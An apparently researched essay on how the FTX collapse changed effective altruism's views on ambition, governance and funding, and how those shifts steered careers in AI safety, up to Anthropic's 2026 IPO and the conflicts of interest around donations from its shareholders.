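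Todd was most worried about people at the extreme end of "aggressive optimizing", who are overconfident in a narrow view and act on it ambitiously even when that breaks important norms. He wanted EA's culture to be more hostile to this style, and he became more sceptical of encouraging people to try to become billionaires. But he still advised young people to aim high. These goals conflict, because calls for ambition reach reckless students as well as the cautious ones who need encouragement.

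Todd thought many critics focused on ideas because ideas are more interesting, but he put more blame on failings of personality and governance. Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian before he encountered EA, and Todd thought that without longtermism he would have supported animal welfare instead. Todd wanted larger organisations to have boards that really evaluate the chief executive, and suggested that EA groups might refuse donations from organisations without adequate governance. He also wanted a simple rule against doing anything that seems clearly wrong by common sense, however large the expected benefit.

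Todd did think ideas played some role, because radical views could attract aggressive optimizers and help them excuse what they did. He suggested that EA should be less welcoming to "proudly self-identified & gung-ho utilitarians", which started a long argument in the comments. A self-described proud utilitarian thought Bankman-Fried's ambition and callousness were more to blame than his concern for wellbeing. Others pointed out that Marxists and religious believers also put their own idea of the good first, and that people have justified extreme acts as a way to prevent rights violations. Todd replied that utilitarianism is more explicit about maximising than most ideologies, and that it weakens the usual safeguards by letting the greater good override law, virtue and moral rules.

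One commenter cited research linking psychopathy to utilitarian answers in moral dilemmas, and reasoned that if 2% of people are psychopaths, and psychopaths are twice as likely as others to be utilitarians, then about 4% of utilitarians are psychopaths. Another user objected that psychopaths who give utilitarian answers may have no interest in joining a movement devoted to charity. Todd pointed to a psychological model that separates willingness to harm some people for the sake of others from equal concern for everyone, and expected the willingness to harm to be the problem. He said he was mainly worried about people who are very confident in utilitarianism and have no qualms about acting on it.

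Such people would be hard to screen for in any case. One commenter suspected that people with manipulative personalities may be better than average at appearing virtuous. Another preferred to assume that anyone might act without integrity, and to design organisations accordingly. These comments support Todd's advice on governance more than his advice on judging character, because a board that checks the accounts can catch a thief regardless of the thief's beliefs or charm.

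### Hubris and unaccountable power

Critics outside the movement, or at its edge, focused more on its power and self-image. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* compares EA to a cult, with rituals of self-denial for ordinary members, privileges for leaders and a vision of a corrupt world giving way to a new one. It cites the fifteenth-century manor house near Oxford that the Centre for Effective Altruism bought for £15 million, enough, the magazine says, to save 3,458 lives through malaria prevention. This overstates the cost, because the house can be resold. The true cost is the upkeep, any loss on the sale and whatever the money could have done in the meantime. But the figure does show why the purchase looked bad for a movement that asks donors to think in lives saved.

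The sense of mission has survived FTX's collapse. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a new cohort of students who focus almost entirely on the danger of AI causing human extinction and believe they are among the only people trying to save the world. This belief is flattering, but it can be roughly true when a problem is neglected. Todd agreed with critics that EA could not manage existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) on everyone's behalf. He said it would be "a terrible failure" if EA's members ended up as the only people trying, and that far more people and major governments needed to be involved.

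The philosopher Leif Wenar extended the criticism beyond FTX in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, a 2024 essay in Wired. According to *I still wanted to help* (Kattullus, 2024), the essay covers Bankman-Fried and other billionaires, Peter Singer and other philosophers, and GiveWell and the wider network of EA charities. FTX is much weaker evidence against some of these targets than others. Todd pointed out, for example, that the fraud is very little evidence about whether GiveWell's research is correct.

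Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) grants that GiveWell does more good than harm, but doubts that the same is true of the whole movement, which "went all in" on Bankman-Fried. It suggests that the interests of billionaires, and of academics who need research jobs, have captured EA's thinking. It also worries that earning-to-give careers may themselves harm the world's poorest. If so, critics would not need to propose a better alternative before asking people to stop. The author calls this judgement "uncalculated", and the argument depends on a balance of harms that the author has not worked out.

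Todd doubted that Bankman-Fried had much influence on which causes EA supported, because the Future Fund mainly backed ones that members already considered important. But he agreed that Bankman-Fried had changed EA's culture, for instance by making people more willing to take risks. He also thought it would be hard for EA to depend less on rich donors. By his estimate, one billionaire can give as much as 5,000 Google engineers who each donate 30% of their income, and the movement didn't have that many people.

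A group of members who published a long critique in early 2023 said many others agreed with them but kept quiet for fear of losing jobs, funding and access to EA events. Todd saw little reason to think that more democratic funding would have prevented the fraud, and noted that the Future Fund had done more than any other funder to spread out its decisions. He was probably right about the fraud, since regrantors had no say in how FTX handled deposits. But this doesn't answer the complaint about fear, because people can still be afraid to criticise the source of the money when a funder shares out its grant decisions widely.

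### Ambition as status and as motive

Ozy Brennan, a blogger and effective altruist, has argued on both sides. In early 2024, in a passage quoted in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, Brennan complained that EA's showy spending had become tied to status. In Brennan's view, people admire those who travel, have adventures and meet the famous, and "it's cool and high-status to save the world". Brennan did not object to good salaries, or to making 99 failed bets to get one success, but feared that members would start to enjoy the adventure and forget that every dollar could help save a life. The FTX money had been gone for more than a year by then, so easy money cannot fully explain the problem.

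Brennan defended ambition in *EA Definitions Series: Ambition* (2025). The successful effective altruists Brennan knew were like a novelist improving her craft or a speedrunner, who tries to finish a video game as fast as possible. They didn't think in terms of guilt, though people often describe EA that way, as if buying a cookie were as bad as letting a child drown. Healthy ambitious people find high standards exciting, and there is always something more to attempt. Brennan's principle was that you *can* do hard things, not that you must, and anyone who has gone far enough may stop and rest. Giving away 10% of your income is already a big achievement.

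This is a kinder motive than guilt, though it may not work for everyone. One reader had the impression that effective altruists quite often push themselves into spirals of self-loathing, and another thought many graduate students felt guilty about being inadequate. Brennan's two arguments are compatible, because people can enjoy demanding work without caring much about how impressive it looks. But speedrunners can check their times and novelists can hear from readers, while someone trying to improve the distant future may never find out whether they succeeded. Brennan's account of ambition includes asking whether an action will make everything worse, and not taking it if so. When results are this hard to see, people may need others' help to answer that question honestly.

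## How the push steered careers in AI safety

80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so people were already going into AI safety before the push for ambition. The push changed what they might try there. Until May 2023 the organisation listed founding a new project on a top problem among its "priority paths", the careers it recommended most highly. In 2022 anyone who followed that advice could apply to the Future Fund, which wanted new projects and decided quickly.

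### What the money paid for

Some of FTX's money paid for ways into the field. AI Safety Camp, which received some of it through grants, lets newcomers test whether the work suits them by joining a remote project alongside a degree or a job. Lightcone opened offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related causes, and spent about $110,000 a month on rent, food and contractors. About 500 to 600 people used the offices. Habryka said in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* that the Future Fund supplied a good deal of Lightcone's income in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, also disclosed a grant from the Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Funding from FTX*. The Atlas Fellowship offered school students scholarships of $50,000 with no conditions attached.

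The clearest evidence that money steered careers comes from people who had to change course when it disappeared. The effect of advice is harder to show. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2023 that new projects had recently proliferated, but advice and money had both encouraged this, and some founders would have gone ahead without either. Estimates of how many people were affected are guesswork. In 2026 a Forum commenter recalled many people leaving jobs that let them donate so they could start AI safety organisations, and guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career sacrifices that made sense only while FTX's money lasted.

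### When the grants stopped

After the collapse, AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 in case FTX's creditors claimed it back. The following June it froze a year's salary for three staff. Its operations coordinator had to leave, and two organisers ran the next camp as volunteers.

Reuters reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) that some university researchers never received money the Fund had promised, and others were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. Korbinian Kettnaker had to drop out of a PhD at Cambridge. According to Longterm Wiki, he did not realise at first that the news about FTX would affect him.

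New founders were also exposed to FTX's collapse. A software developer had started the Altruistic Agency in January 2022 to give EA organisations technical help. The push encouraged ventures like this, though this one was not an AI safety project. In *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency*, the founder wrote that all funding for the next year had "suddenly evaporated".

Other funders filled part of the gap. Open Philanthropy kept making some small, urgent grants during its funding pause, and expected many other applicants to wait about a month. It also gave $753,162 to support career changes for people who had lost Future Fund grants. But money was still short in 2023, when a representative of the Long-Term Future Fund, another EA grantmaker, confirmed in *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* that the fund could use more.

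Todd estimated that the funding bar had doubled, taking into account future donations as well as the money already lost. He also reported Open Philanthropy's estimate that about 45% of recent longtermist grants would fall below its new bar. A researcher with one of those grants could do everything they had promised and still not get another.

The higher bar also changed the comparison between working in a field and paying for others to work in it. Suppose an engineer who donates $50,000 a year quits to run a project that costs $100,000 a year. The move takes $150,000 a year away from other projects. If the last dollar that funders spend does one unit of good, the new project has to do at least 150,000 units to justify the move. If the bar doubles to two units per dollar, the project has to do 300,000. An engineer who quit in early 2022 for a project worth 200,000 units would have met the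 old bar but not the new one, and might not have been able to return to their old job.

Todd similarly thought that ordinary earning to give, such as working as a software engineer and donating, had become more valuable relative to other paths. He also thought it was an even worse idea than before to depend on EA for a living, for instance by having no skills that anyone else would pay for.

### The founder path loses its place

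80,000 Hours removed founding a new project from its priority paths in May 2023 and reclassified it as "high-impact but especially competitive". It said that FTX's collapse had changed the funding available, and that a typical extra project would probably add less because so many new ones were already under way. Neither reason concerns fraud or recklessness, and the first would weaken if large donations returned.

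Other changes dealt more directly with conduct. 80,000 Hours made Bankman-Fried a negative example in its advice on earning to give, and became more sceptical of highly ambitious versions of that career without ruling them out. It added a lot of advice on avoiding accidental harm, published a newsletter on character and a blog post by Todd on moderation, and began vetting its case studies more carefully. Staff softened the wording in *Be more ambitious* as part of a wider edit, which they made because they thought it plausible that naive maximising had contributed to the decisions at FTX. They still believed many people underrated ambition in doing good, but they now thought it more important to stress the downsides.

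80,000 Hours supported better governance across the movement, but focused on individual attitudes because it mainly advises individuals. This focus limits what the changes could achieve, because a warning about character only works on readers who think it applies to them.

### Doubts about where these careers lead

One common plan for AI safety is to get thoughtful people into influential positions at AI companies so that they can make the hard decisions at a crucial moment. Todd did not reject this plan, but he became more sceptical of it because it depends on those people having good character. He also concluded that nobody should expect well-meaning colleagues to restrain a dangerous leader, especially a strong-willed one, which is a problem for anyone who joins an AI company hoping to be a restraining influence.

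Habryka raised the more basic question of whether recruiting people into AI safety did more harm than good. Lightcone closed its Berkeley offices in March 2023. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023) published the reasons they had given the people who worked there. The offices helped the whole field grow, so Habryka thought they were worth running only if the field was roughly on track, and he had come to doubt that it was. He believed that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that much safety research was hard to distinguish from work that makes AI more capable.

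One of Habryka's examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He guessed that research on this method had removed an obstacle to selling AI products, which brought in investment and may have set off a race between Microsoft and Google. He also thought the method could make a dangerous system look safe.

He was uneasy about Anthropic in particular. As he understood its plan, the company would build advanced AI itself so that more careful people would have influence when the technology became dangerous. The plan relied on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he thought he could judge their character only slightly better than that of FTX's leaders.

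His colleague Ben Pace was more concerned about the people arriving. More of them seemed to want an interesting, well-paid job, and one interviewee often could not tell whether newcomers were curious about research or working out how to get rewards. But he also complained that people in the offices "did not have great aspirations for themselves or each other". If he was right, the years of abundant money had brought in careerists without making the people around them more ambitious.

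These are the judgements of two insiders, and Habryka admitted that some of his unease might come from disliking how professional his surroundings had become. But he wrote his main list of worries in October 2022, before FTX collapsed. One reader of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* disputed his claim that many researchers mainly wanted to make the field look legitimate, and thought most were just trying to make progress. Pace spoke to 16 people before the closure and learned of benefits he had not known about.

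Lightcone later focused on Lighthaven, a venue that mostly hosts events and programmes. Lighthaven charges for most things, which the team thought made people less sycophantic. It gives permanent space to only 10 to 20 people, while more than 100 had access to the old offices.

Supporters of these careers can cite AI Safety Camp, which says that its alumni have founded 10 organisations and that it has led to 43 jobs in AI safety. One commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* said that about four of the six people on their interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, had attended the camp. The commenter thought other training programmes were far too small to meet the field's needs.

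Habryka doubted the value of much of the work, so counting jobs does not answer his objection. But the camp has also supported campaigns to slow AI down and research on the limits of controlling it. His objection applies much less to these than to jobs at AI companies, because neither helps a company build a more powerful model.

### A narrower focus and a new call for ambition

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. It thought that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, that relatively few people were working on the risks, and that time to act before laws and norms took shape was limited. It planned to keep its old material online and continue listing some jobs in other fields, but to do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It called the decision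 a bet that might fail. It still did not think everyone should work on AI, and it warned that people at AI companies could accidentally do a lot of harm.

A commenter, Rocky, would have preferred a separate organisation for AI. Rocky thought smaller groups could not soon replace the trust and recognition that 80,000 Hours had built over thirteen years. Rocky also argued that if AGI is only five years away, people who reduce nuclear and pandemic risks need to do their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast. A staff member replied that the website did not reflect the urgency staff felt, and that work on those risks still counted when it helped AI go well. If 80,000 Hours is wrong about AI, nearly all its new advice will be wrong for the same reason.

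In February 2026 Matt Beard, one of its career advisers, called for more ambition in a post written in a personal capacity. He had held about 500 advising calls over the preceding year. He began with a recent interview in which MacAskill said that people were systematically not ambitious enough and that their ambition should match the scale of the problems they faced.

Todd's 2021 argument was about the odds of a very large success, but Beard's was mostly about effort. Beard wanted altruists to borrow a little of the drive of people such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the US president Lyndon Johnson. He thought most extremely ambitious people wasted their drive on status or wealth, and that people working on AI had a special obligation to "fight like hell". He did not want readers to copy everything about these men, and he warned about burnout and that a thousand founders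 fail for every one who succeeds like Huang.

Matching ambition to the scale of a problem isn't straightforward, because a bigger problem makes success more valuable but doesn't make it more likely. It can also make mistakes more harmful.

Several commenters raised objections. One of them, Mo, treated effectiveness as judgement multiplied by ambition and appetite for risk, and thought judgement was scarcer in EA than ambition. Mo also thought large problems need trust and cooperation more than individual intensity, and that impressionable readers might learn the wrong lesson from Huang and Johnson. Beard largely agreed, and said he might write about judgement and cooperation in future.

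Another commenter had seen ambitious friends lose sight of their goals, for instance by starting a software business that used AI agents instead of making such agents safe. Someone else worried that early employees of the leading AI companies were ambitious people who had ended up doing harm. A practical objection to the emphasis on effort was that longer hours can at most double or triple what a person gets done, while a better goal can easily multiply it by ten.

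Calls to found new projects returned later that year. One Forum writer argued that a stock market listing by Anthropic would bring far more money into AI safety than the field was ready to direct, and urged readers to become grantmakers or founders. The writer cited an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluated AI safety grants. Three investigators at Coefficient Giving had handled more than $140 million of technical safety grants in 2025, up from $40 million the year before, and the grantmaker saw little change in impact per dollar as it expanded. Todd had earlier diagnosed a shortage of people who can lead projects, and people who can judge them now seem scarce as well.

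One of 80,000 Hours' two reasons for removing founding from its priority paths, the loss of funding, is weaker than it was in 2023. But such calls are not evidence that 80,000 Hours has restored founding to those paths.

### Donations from Anthropic's staff

In December 2025, the Forum user jenn returned to the worries of early 2022 in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*. Jenn argued that when FTX collapsed, the movement had barely begun to discuss what abundant money does to a community built on trust, and that money from Anthropic could make the same problems much worse. One commenter thought this was premature because Anthropic's staff might never get rich, and if they did, they could give directly to charities they liked rather than through EA. The commenter added that if a lot of money did arrive, the movement could adapt then.

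Another donor concluded that it was better to give before the new money came. If a charity expects $1.1 million this year and $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 would increase its income by 9% this year or by only 1% next year. Giving early is also safer than changing careers, because the donation still does good if the expected money never appears.

The 2026 post on grantmaking at first treated the listing as certain. An Anthropic employee replied that a company can prepare for a listing without going through with it, and the author added a note saying so. The commenter who remembered people quitting their jobs before FTX's collapse advised against basing any hard-to-reverse career decision on the listing.

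Anthropic's IPO went ahead on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but that money belongs to the company. The donations would come mainly from its shareholders. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that the seven co-founders had said they would give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also planned to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, described what this generosity costs other investors.

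Most of the money has yet to arrive. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026), but many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Charities are already preparing. Pollard reported that GiveDirectly had secured investment in a supply chain for the mobile phones its recipients need, and that Coefficient Giving had increased its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in expectation of more funding. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, said that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

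Like Bankman-Fried's fortune, this wealth is mostly on paper and depends on the value of one young company. The co-founders' pledge is worth more than four times his estimated fortune in 2022, but its value would halve if the share price halved. One Forum commenter noted that the pledges are not legally binding.

Anthropic also differs from FTX in important ways. It has seven co-founders and about 5,300 employees, who can support different causes and need not all stop giving at once. At least one co-founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children. Anthropic is now a listed company and must publish audited accounts, whereas FTX was private. A fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce future gifts but would not normally force charities to return past ones, a risk some FTX grantees faced.

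For AI safety, though, the new money creates a sharper conflict of interest. Bankman-Fried's fortune came mainly from cryptocurrency, so he had relatively little to lose if researchers concluded that AI companies should stop, while Anthropic's shareholders could lose a great deal. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objected to the listing because it had made so many effective altruists rich, but a commenter on jenn's post was more worried about the money's effect on the movement's judgement. Even if donors demanded nothing, grantmakers might stop recommending campaigns to pause AI, and writers might stop defending them, for fear of annoying people whose money they hoped to receive.

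A commenter on the grantmaking post predicted that the donations would go overwhelmingly to technical research within or alongside AI companies, and the post's author broadly agreed. The prediction is still conjecture, because most of the donors have not yet shown what they will fund.

The commenter on jenn's post suggested that organisations disclose how much they receive from donors with large stakes in AI, and cap it at a share of their budgets. Those working on the most sensitive questions could refuse large gifts from such donors, or get long-term funding with some protection against losing it because of what they say. Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. The commenter pointed out that this may just pass the conflict of interest on to whoever received the shares.
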